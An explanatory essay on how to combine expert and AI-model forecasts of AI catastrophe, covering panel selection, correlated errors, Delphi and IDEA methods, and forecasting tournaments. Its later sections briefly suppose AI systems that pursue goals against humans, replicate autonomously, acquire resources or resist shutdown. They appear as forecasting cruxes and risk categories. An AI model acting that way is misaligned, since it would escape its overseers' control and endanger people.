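Suppose that half of the people who look into AI risk become concerned if the danger is real, and only a tenth do if it isn't. Suppose also that concerned people are four times as likely to end up on an expert panel. The panel will then be 80% concerned if the danger is real and 31% concerned if it isn't. Both figures overstate the share of people who became concerned after looking into the risk, but they differ enough that a mostly concerned panel is still evidence of danger. An aggregator who knew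 about the factor of four could correct for the overrepresentation.

The weak point in this defence is its assumption that studying the question leads people to different conclusions depending on the truth. If the arguments are equally persuasive whatever the truth is, the panel will have the same share of worried people in both cases, and their concern is not evidence either way. Some evidence suggests that temperament matters. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who gave higher risks from AI also gave higher risks from pathogens and nuclear weapons. Knowledge of machine learning wouldn't obviously make someone more worried about nuclear war. The pattern is not conclusive, since a person could expect AI to worsen both of the other dangers.

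The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found the two groups about equally accurate on the XPT questions that have resolved, so accuracy on other questions doesn't favor either group. It seems reasonable to include both, fix their weights before anyone answers, and recruit some specialists who have thought about AI risk and remain unworried, since an open call is most likely to miss them.

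### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

AI models don't drop out of a panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard that opened in September 2026, relies entirely on them.

The panel consists of the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many benchmarks, with no more than one model from each family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The published forecast is the unweighted median of the four.

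The Forecasting Research Institute gave these results for 10 September 2026, using the same threshold of 10% of the population for both kinds of catastrophe:

| Period | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By the end of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

These figures imply an AI risk of about 0.3% a year from 2031 to 2050 and half that afterwards, so the risk in the models' forecasts is highest fairly soon. LEAP's human experts gave lower probabilities of AI catastrophe, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

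To show how the risk depends on AI progress, AIRO also has each model forecast the top score on the capabilities index six months ahead, then forecast the risks again assuming faster or slower progress than expected. When the assumed score was at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast, the forecast chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. Other questions cover epidemics, cyber incidents and misalignment incidents, with severity thresholds that either deaths or economic damage can meet (for example, 100,000 deaths or $220 billion). The dashboard's closest question to AI takeover is about "AI-enabled human disempowerment", but the institute's launch announcement gives no probability for it.

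For an AI catastrophe by 2050, the four forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), and the published median was 6%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so both middle forecasts were between 4.5% and 7.5%. Opus 5's forecast could have been 0.001% without changing the median. But if a new model replaced one of the middle two and also forecast 1.5%, the median would fall to between 3% and 4.5%, even without new evidence about the risk. Because the panel changes whenever a more capable model arrives, anyone following AIRO over time needs to look at the individual forecasts as well as the median.

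### How many opinions four models amount to

Four forecasts within a factor of five of one another agree much more closely than the invented panel, whose answers differ by a factor of 300. This agreement is reassuring only if the forecasters could easily have disagreed.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, the median was 5% and the middle 90% answered between 0% and 70%. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones. The models had no web access, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes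 that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. They plausibly echo what people have written, including the published results of expert polls, so an aggregator who adds a model to a human panel may count some people's opinions twice.

More expensive models also gave higher estimates. The estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% at the cheapest end of the price range to 13.2% at the most expensive end. Price is a rough proxy for capability, so a panel of the most capable models, such as AIRO's, may give higher estimates. This could reflect a better understanding of the danger or only more exposure to writing about it, and the same uncertainty applies to the human experts.

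A standard formula shows how much independence matters. Suppose n forecasters make errors of the same typical size, with an average correlation of r between any two of them. If σ² is the variance of one forecaster's error, the variance of their average error is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

A panel of m fully independent forecasters would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasters:

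m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to the statistician Kish's 1965 work on survey design. For four forecasters with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 4/(1 + 3 × 0.5), or 1.6.

| Average correlation | 4 forecasters count as | 40 forecasters count as | Upper limit for any panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 40 | none |
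| 0.2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The last row uses a value measured in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro asked three older models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to forecast 568 resolved questions without web search. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Spiro suggests three possible reasons: the models learned from much of the same internet text, were trained with similar human feedback, and share the same basic architecture. All three also overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts can't remove this shared bias.

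The figure of 0.77 probably overstates the problem, though. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and an unpredictable outcome shifts everyone's error in the same direction. Two perfect forecasters who both gave a coin a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure. Spiro contrasts the models with people, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions. For a one-off catastrophe, the relevant error is the gap between a forecast and the best estimate anyone could make today, and no one can measure that gap.

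Other evidence still points to heavy overlap between models. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested every way of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one model, on 113 questions. The best combination included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and a model fine-tuned for forecasting. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, on a scale where 100 is perfect foresight, because the other could replace it. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points because its forecasts were less like the others', even though it ranked only third in accuracy on its own.

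Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, reached a similar conclusion by letting an algorithm learn how much weight to give each of 15 models. Models with more independent errors tended to get more weight (a correlation of 0.48), while accuracy had almost no correlation with weight (−0.08). With only 15 models, the first correlation could be chance. On new questions, the learned weights had a Brier score of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for a simple average, but this was only slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

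Forecasters other than language models also make correlated errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, a 2025 analysis of pooled COVID-19 forecasts, reports that the combined forecast improved on a simple baseline by 34% and estimates that unbiased, independent models would have improved on it by 97%. The 97% seems too high, since averaging 28 independent forecasts divides the typical error by the square root of 28, which would give an improvement of about 84%. The combined forecast still fell far short of either figure. Human experts who read the same books and attend the same meetups also share errors. If the correlation among the XPT's 80 experts were 0.5, their average would be about as accurate as that of two independent experts.

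AIRO's design partly reduces the overlap by having each model do its own research, so they may read different pages, and by allowing only one model per family, which excludes near-duplicates. But all four models come from two companies and are chosen for capability rather than difference. According to *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, earlier studies found that more capable models have more strongly correlated errors. Replacing one of the four with a slightly weaker model from another developer might therefore improve the panel.

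How an aggregator counts the models can matter more than their forecasts. Suppose all four AIRO models gave 12.3% for 2100 and joined the invented panel. Counting them as four members would raise the panel's median from 2% to 12.3%, while counting them as one would raise it to 6%. With averaged log odds, the estimate would rise from 2.1% to 4.7% if they counted as four members, or to 2.9% if they counted as one. Unless someone can show that the models' errors are largely independent, a single vote is closer to what the formula supports.

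## Running a Delphi panel

Panellists know different things, so an organiser may want them to exchange reasons before anyone combines their answers. In a meeting, the most senior or talkative person can end up determining the group's estimate. The Delphi method instead uses written rounds, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and answer again.

### The procedure

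For the invented panel, a Delphi exercise would run like this:

1. The facilitator sends out the question, and each of the five panellists answers privately and writes down their reasons.
2. The facilitator circulates all the answers and reasons without names.
3. Each panellist privately answers again, and may keep the same number.
4. The facilitator repeats the feedback and revision until the answers stop changing.
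5. The facilitator combines the final answers with a formula.

Private first answers guard against anchoring, the tendency to start from a number one has just seen and adjust too little. Anonymity guards against deference and lets panellists abandon an answer without embarrassment. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, notes that whoever talks most in a meeting has a lot of influence over the result, although how much people talk is barely related to how much they know. Written reasons help the facilitator spot misread questions. If a panellist's reasons are all about human extinction when the question is about the death of 10% of people, the facilitator can point this out before the next round. Because a formula combines the final answers, nobody has to bargain over a joint figure.

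*Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual stopping rule, which is to continue rounds until answers change little or not at all. Continuing until people agree would instead put pressure on anyone with an unusual view.

Some designs apply such pressure anyway. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which people whose answers fall outside the middle half of the group have to defend or reconsider them. On the invented panel the middle half runs from 0.5% to 10%, so only the panellists at 0.1% and 30% would have to do this. They could avoid it by moving to 0.5% and 10%, which would make the highest answer 20 times the lowest instead of 300 times, without anyone having learned anything. It seems fairer to ask everyone for reasons, including the person at 2%.

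Bolger and Wright reviewed the social psychology in *Improving the Delphi process* and concluded that panellists still face pressure to agree with the majority when they are anonymous. They also warn that panellists may treat another person's confidence as a sign of status, even when it is a poor guide to expertise.

### The first panel

The method comes from the RAND Corporation, where Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer introduced repeated rounds with controlled feedback in 1953. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), they described the aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts".

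The first Delphi panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Heise's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* paraphrases their question as how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the USA. The highest of the first answers was a hundred times the lowest (5,000 against 50), but by the end it was only about twice the lowest (360 against 167). The panel succeeded only in bringing its answers closer together, because the event had no precedent and nobody has been able to check the result.

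Dalkey later divided the information available to decision-makers into knowledge, opinion and speculation. He saw Delphi mainly as a way of handling opinion, for which there is some evidence but not enough to settle the matter. He thought some of his results might also apply to speculation, but questioned how useful "refined speculation" would be to them. Forecasts of an AI takeover are probably closer to speculation than answers to the almanac questions he used in his experiments.

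### Evidence on accuracy

Dalkey ran those experiments in 1968 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 people gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 factual questions. More often than not, anonymous feedback made a group's estimate more accurate and face-to-face discussion made it less accurate.

Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), written and published at RAND, called conventional Delphi "unreliable and scientifically unvalidated" and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires.

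Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the accumulated experiments in 1999. They counted how often Delphi groups did better than the alternatives:

| Compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical groups (pooled answers, no interaction) | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary interacting groups | 5 | 1 | 2 |

If Delphi made no difference and the studies were independent, a split at least as uneven as the 12 to 2 result for Delphi over simple pooling would occur about 1% of the time. For the 5 to 1 result over meetings, the chance is 22%, so the evidence for that advantage is much weaker. These counts also don't measure the size of the improvement, and they would be too favourable to Delphi if researchers were less likely to publish disappointing results.

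Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. They also warned that laboratory versions often differ from the original in panel expertise and the kind of feedback. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, notes that the few validation studies often omit the relevant conditions, so it is hard to tell which parts of the procedure help.

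A later experiment suggests that the advantage over meetings is small. *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (2010) assigned 227 people to 44 groups, 11 for each method, and gave them ten factual questions whose answers were percentages. Overall accuracy did not differ statistically significantly among the four methods. Delphi was as accurate as meetings on eight questions and more accurate on two. However, nobody on these panels held information that the others lacked, and sharing such information is one of the main reasons to run a Delphi.

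### The IDEA protocol

Researchers in Melbourne developed a variant called IDEA, for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Participants first research the question and answer privately. They then see the group's answers and discuss them directly, by email, online or in person, while a facilitator asks for counterarguments and clears up ambiguous wording. Finally, they each give a second private answer, and the facilitator averages the second answers without asking anyone to agree. Direct discussion makes the process less anonymous but more likely to catch misunderstandings.

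In IDEA, experts also give their lowest and highest plausible values before their best estimate. Bounds on the probability of a unique event can't be checked against a true value, as bounds on a quantity such as rainfall can. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues justify the probability bounds mainly as a way to make people think harder about the best estimate.

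*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the procedure on future conditions at the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and starfish density. Seventy-six people were randomly assigned to eight groups and answered the first round, and 58 stayed for the second. The researchers could score 13 of the 14 questions within months. Of the 44 people who changed at least one best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall, as did six of the eight groups.

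The second round improved accuracy modestly. On the study's error score, where zero is perfect and 0.31 is the worst possible for any question, the median individual scored 0.042 in the first round. Averaging the answers within each group lowered the median group's error to 0.032, and discussion and revision then lowered it to 0.027. The second round therefore reduced error by about half as much as averaging had.

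The improvement seems to have come largely from a few big corrections. In the median group, only 52% of changes to the group's average brought it closer to the truth. But one participant corrected an estimate of starfish density from 60 to 0.6 after seeing the feedback, when the true value was 0.14. Another had placed the reef near the wrong town. A panel on AI catastrophe could benefit from the same kind of correction, because it can find out that a panellist has misread the question without waiting for the outcome.

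Hanea, Burgman and colleagues used data from a US intelligence forecasting tournament, in which 150 people working in groups of about ten answered 155 questions over four years. One question was whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. Most people who changed their forecasts moved them towards the eventual outcome. Those who commented more also had better scores, though this may be because people who know more have more to contribute. Discussion also made participants more confident, but the researchers found no reliable relationship between confidence and accuracy.

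Neither study had a control group that answered twice without feedback or discussion. Both sets of researchers acknowledge that some of the improvement might therefore come from thinking about the question a second time. However, Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) report in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* that IDEA performed well relative to a prediction market and an equally weighted average of forecasts.

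Discussion can also make people's errors more alike. Suppose it raises the average correlation between ten panellists' errors from 0.2 to 0.3. The formula for the effective number of independent forecasters then gives 2.7 instead of 3.6, so the variance of each person's error has to fall by about a quarter for the group forecast to stay as accurate. On the tournament questions, discussion seems to have been worthwhile. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* found that the loss of independence was modest and that better group accuracy made up for it.

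These results don't show that a panel has to be large. In the reef study, pooling all 58 people did no better than the average group of five to nine. Bolger and colleagues found that group size had no effect on how much opinions improved, although Dalkey's groups were still gaining accuracy at 29 members. A small panel needs spare members, since a quarter of the reef participants left after the first round. The reef groups did slightly better without the leavers' first answers. On a catastrophe panel, though, leavers may hold different views from those who stay, so it would be safer to calculate the result with and without their answers.

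### Agreement without accuracy

Delphi's supporters claim that answers converge and that they converge on the truth. The first claim is well established. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that in most of the RAND exercises it describes, a wide spread of answers shrank with every round. But people can converge for reasons unrelated to the truth.

Suppose nobody on the invented panel offers new evidence, but each member thinks the others might know something and so moves halfway towards the median on the log-odds scale in every round.

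| Round | Panellist A | Panellist B | Panellist C | Panellist D | Panellist E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Second | 0.45% | 1.0% | 2% | 4.5% | 8.6% |
| Third | 0.95% | 1.4% | 2% | 3.0% | 4.2% |

By the third round, the highest answer is only about four times the lowest, and the panel looks close to a consensus. The median has been 2% since the first round. The calculation doesn't use the true probability, so the table would be the same whether the risk were 0.02% or 20%.

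In his 1969 report, Dalkey found that panellists' average change of opinion depended both on how far they were from the group's median and on how far they were from the true answer. Movement towards the median produces agreement. The group also becomes more accurate if the people furthest from the truth move the most, perhaps because they know they were guessing. Dalkey could measure this effect because he took his questions from reference books and so had the true answers. An organiser of a panel on AI catastrophe can measure how far each person moved towards the median, but not whether the move made their forecast more accurate.

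One outcome wouldn't be enough to show whether Delphi improves probability forecasts. A test needs many resolved questions, and so far these have been about reefs, elections and the like.

The disagreement that Delphi reduces can be useful information. Dalkey found that the average error in the first round rose linearly with the spread of the answers, so a wide spread was a warning that the group might be far off. If feedback narrows the spread without improving the answers, a reader who sees only the last round loses that warning. Organisers should publish the first answers alongside the final ones. They could also ask everyone who changes an answer whether they had misread the question, learned a fact, or simply given weight to what the others thought, which adds no new evidence to the group.

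### The 2026 study of 272 AI experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a large Delphi study in which most of the questions concern events without precedent. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Of those experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds, a much higher rate than among the experts in the XPT.

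The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Participants rated only the risks in which they said they had expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. This keeps people from guessing about subjects they don't know, but in the reef study, people who rated their own knowledge more highly were not noticeably more accurate. Saeri and colleagues also point out that people who specialise in a risk may be unusually worried about it.

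For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for a world in which organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The top level, catastrophic harm, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or equivalent harm of another kind, such as the global collapse of democracy.

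Under business as usual, the mean probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are some of the highest:

| Risk | Experts | Business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
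| Competition between AI developers or states | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures may be high largely because of how the top level is defined. Concentration of power could reach that level through a permanent authoritarian regime without anyone dying, and a cyberattack could reach it through financial losses alone. LEAP's experts, whose definition requires the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, gave a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. The scale also has a gap above $10 billion, where the second-highest level stops, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had to choose between two levels that both excluded it.

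A reader also cannot combine the 18 risks into one. If they were independent and each had a 10% probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But Saeri and colleagues warn that the outcomes are probably correlated, and the experts never estimated the chance of at least one catastrophe. Some categories overlap too. An AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

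In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that 10% is only a convenient reference level. They depart from this caution later in the paper, when they argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That argument is much weaker unless 10% is at least roughly right as an estimate of the real risk. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, has a headline stating that the 18 risks "carry ≥10% probability" of catastrophe, although the sentence below it attributes the judgment to the experts.

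The published figures also don't show how much the Delphi rounds contributed. Participants received histograms of the group's answers, the comments, and an AI-written summary of the comments. The data are public, but the paper and its supplements don't report how far the answers moved between rounds. The supplements show an example of feedback on harm severity only for the third round, so participants may have had just one informed chance to revise their catastrophe estimates. The survey also filled in people's earlier answers, which saved effort but made keeping an answer easier than changing it. Even if the answers moved little between rounds, that wouldn't show that people had reconsidered and stood by their views.

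After three rounds, the experts still disagreed most sharply about the probability of catastrophe, although their overall ratings of expected harm clustered around the middle of the scale. This matters because the study reports means. If 80 out of 100 experts say 2% and the other 20 say 45%, the mean is 10.6%, so the risk passes the 10% mark even though most of the panel put it far lower.

Experts also disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities, concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems than about cybercrime, which has a record that can partly anchor estimates. Saeri and colleagues link this difference to the absence of historical base rates, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. Experts struggled to apply a scale built around harm to humans to the welfare of AI systems. On misalignment, some argued that AI systems have no goals of their own, while others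 expected harm that might be unlikely but "rapidly catastrophic". More feedback can clear up a misunderstanding about the scale, but people with such different views of the technology may read each other's reasons and still disagree. Saeri and colleagues suggest trying adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

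## Letting forecasters debate in teams and with opponents

In Dalkey's experiments, face-to-face discussion usually made groups less accurate, which gave Delphi organisers a reason to restrict it. But in a much larger experiment on real geopolitical questions, forecasters did better in teams whose members could argue as much as they liked.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a tournament in which five university groups competed to forecast world events. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, ran randomised experiments on its volunteers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, which included 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

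In the first year, some volunteers worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some joined teams of up to 25 people, who shared news and criticised one another's reasoning on a website. The project also randomly chose some people in each condition to take a 45-minute course in probability. The table gives average Brier scores for people who took the course, on questions that stayed open for at least a month. The scores are halved to fit the one-term scale.

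| How they worked | Forecasts in the first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.145 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.180 | 0.170 | 0.115 |
| In a team | 0.175 | 0.150 | 0.095 |

Team members' scores were 13% better than those of people working alone in the first week and 34% better in the last. Across both years and all types of training, the advantage ranged from 5 to 17% in the first week and from 17 to 38% in the last. Teams also updated their forecasts slightly more often, but their advantage remained after Mellers and colleagues adjusted for the number and timing of forecasts. A follow-up by Mellers, Stone and colleagues, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), used more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people and again found that working in a team predicted accuracy. Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence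 Analysis, Research Finds* reports an overall advantage of about 10% in that study.

Teams' advantage grew over a question's life, probably because more news emerged for them to find and share. A panel forecasting an AI catastrophe by 2100 will remain in the equivalent of a question's first week for decades, so the smaller, early figures are the better guide to how much teamwork would help.

These scores also measure individual members, so they don't show whether pooling a team's forecasts is more accurate than pooling those of equally many people who never met. Pooling already provides one benefit of a team, which is access to other people's estimates. But team members beat people who worked alone but could see others' forecasts by 3%, 12% and 17% in the three periods, so something besides the numbers must have helped, such as the exchange of reasons and news. However, the project also taught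 team members to demand good evidence, explain their forecasts and criticise constructively, so the experiment can't separate the effect of this teaching from that of conversation.

The teams also got quick feedback, because questions stayed open for 102 days on average and leader boards showed members their scores. The project scored each team by its median member to avoid conflict within the team. Members who commented more were somewhat more accurate, with a correlation of about 0.2. In the second year, the project put the 60 best performers, the original superforecasters, into five separate teams. These teams updated their forecasts far more often than ordinary teams (7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6) and had a last-week score of 0.035, against 0.08 for ordinary teams. The project selected the superforecasters for skill, so we can't tell from their results how much the teamwork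 added.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) treats discussion and updating as essential to superforecasting and says that teams "consistently outperform individuals". The company has an interest in this claim about teams because it sells superforecasters' work, but the randomised comparison supports the claim on short-range questions.

### When a team shares an error

Mellers and colleagues thought teams might do worse, because people who talk may copy one another or all believe the same bad article.

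Suppose 25 people each have one piece of evidence on a yes-or-no question, and each piece points the right way 70% of the time. If they answer privately, about 18 of them will typically be right, and the majority will be right 98% of the time. If they answer aloud, one after another, then once one answer leads by two, it makes sense for everyone after that to go along with it whatever their own evidence. Economists call this an information cascade, and it lowers the majority's accuracy to 84%. In 58% of such groups all 25 people give the same answer, so answering aloud looks more convincing to an outsider even though it is less reliable.

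People can avoid a cascade by sharing their evidence as well as their forecasts. The project's teams did this, which may be why they outperformed people who saw only the forecasts. But sharing doesn't help when the whole team lacks the same fact or relies on the same wrong assumption.

Trained teams did worse than untrained individuals on one question. In September 2011 the project asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn lethal by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 and untrained individuals 0.66, equivalent to constant forecasts of about 15% and 19%.

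The teams may still have been right to give low probabilities, since unlikely events sometimes happen. With 199 questions, the project could check that its teams' habits improved accuracy overall. A panel forecasting catastrophes can't check this, so an outsider couldn't tell whether its members had corrected an error or come to share one.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger and colleagues warned in 2022 that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. The XPT, which began that June, was an attempt to adapt the format. Its 169 participants first forecast alone. Next they worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and then in mixed teams. In the fourth stage, they saw another team's forecasts and arguments before giving their final forecasts.

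The organisers couldn't reward accuracy about 2100, so on long-range questions they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. They also gave prizes for good written rationales, to encourage people to persuade as well as predict. Hadshar gives these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
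| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' median forecast for a catastrophe by 2030 is 35 times the superforecasters'. For a catastrophe by 2100, it is less than six times as high. For extinction, the ratio falls from 200 by 2030 to 8 by 2100.

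Much of the debate was about how an AI system could kill nearly everyone. Those with low forecasts argued that the logistics would be extremely hard and that an AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places. Those with high forecasts pointed to engineered pathogens and other weapons, and argued that AI systems might need to succeed only once.

After four months of debate, neither side had substantially changed the other's views. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* notes that even the most active participants rarely changed their minds. In the comments, several participants blamed the format. Discussion took place in written threads, and one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting their own reasoning in the meantime. That participant's team consisted of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another wanted to set up calls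 to discuss disagreements in depth, and a third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

### Eight weeks with the other side

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a format that dealt with most of these complaints. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this second attempt.

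In this project, 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants debated whether AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had written good rationales. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Many of them had been recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

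Participants spent eight weeks on this one subject. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours, and the median concerned participant worked for 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. They had to summarise their opponent's view before looking for questions that might resolve their disagreement. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with outside specialists.

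| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only 8% on the log-odds scale. Even that probably overstates how much the participants persuaded each other. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said the reason was the political response to AI after the release of GPT-4, which coincided with the project. Only one cited something like an argument from the other side, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts (a sixth only corrected a typing error) and four lowered them. The group's median rose, but its mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

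The two sides also searched for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's forecasts for 2100. They and the organisers suggested about 250. The most useful one for narrowing their disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI can replicate autonomously, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

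Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its value with two participants under the aliases Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, from the concerned group.

| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Current forecast of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance of a positive METR finding | 15% | 31.5% |
| Forecast after a positive finding | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Forecast if there is none by 2030 | 0.196% | 19.4% |

They now disagree by 22.7 percentage points. A positive finding would increase that to about 30 points and the absence of one would reduce it to about 19. Taking the geometric mean of their odds gives a 22% chance of a positive finding, and weighting the two gaps accordingly gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. The best question that 22 people could find in two months would therefore close about one point of the gap. (Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 1.2 points, using a logarithmic measure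 of disagreement.)

Even that one-point narrowing depends on whose probability of a positive finding is used. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because someone with coherent beliefs can't expect news to move them in a particular direction on average. If they did, they should already have moved. The gap narrows in expectation only because the calculation gives some weight to Blake's view that a positive finding is unlikely.

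The same logic limits how far sceptics can expect their forecasts to move. Someone who now forecasts 0.1% can't coherently see more than a 10% chance that they will later forecast 1% or higher, because their current forecast has to equal the probability-weighted average of their possible future forecasts. They may still be wrong, but they will expect most cruxes to leave their forecast unchanged.

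### Why neither side moved

Most adversarial collaborations don't end in agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of participants reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Those collaborators could at least run studies together, which forecasters can't do for a one-off catastrophe.

**Misunderstanding** explains little of the AI dispute. At the end of the project, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the best arguments on each side, and the summaries mostly matched what the other side had written. Both groups, for instance, listed the sceptics' view that killing everyone is very hard. But the sceptics' summary of the concerned case left out the concerned group's claim that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. This omission matters because the sceptics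 thought disaster would need a long chain of unlikely steps, while some of the concerned group thought survival would. The organisers also judged the summaries themselves, without asking participants whether their opponents had understood them.

Different readings of the question account for more of the disagreement. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, the sceptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%. The ratio between the groups' medians fell from more than 150 to 32, so some of the original disagreement was about whether a few people would survive. The groups still differed by 31 percentage points. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, one reader estimated that only about a quarter of the AI-takeover catastrophes they expected would meet the project's definition.

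The cruxes were also open to interpretation. When asked to imagine an AI that resists being shut down, someone who already expects dangerous AI may picture a system defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a laboratory result that only technically counts. They would then forecast from the same question with different events in mind.

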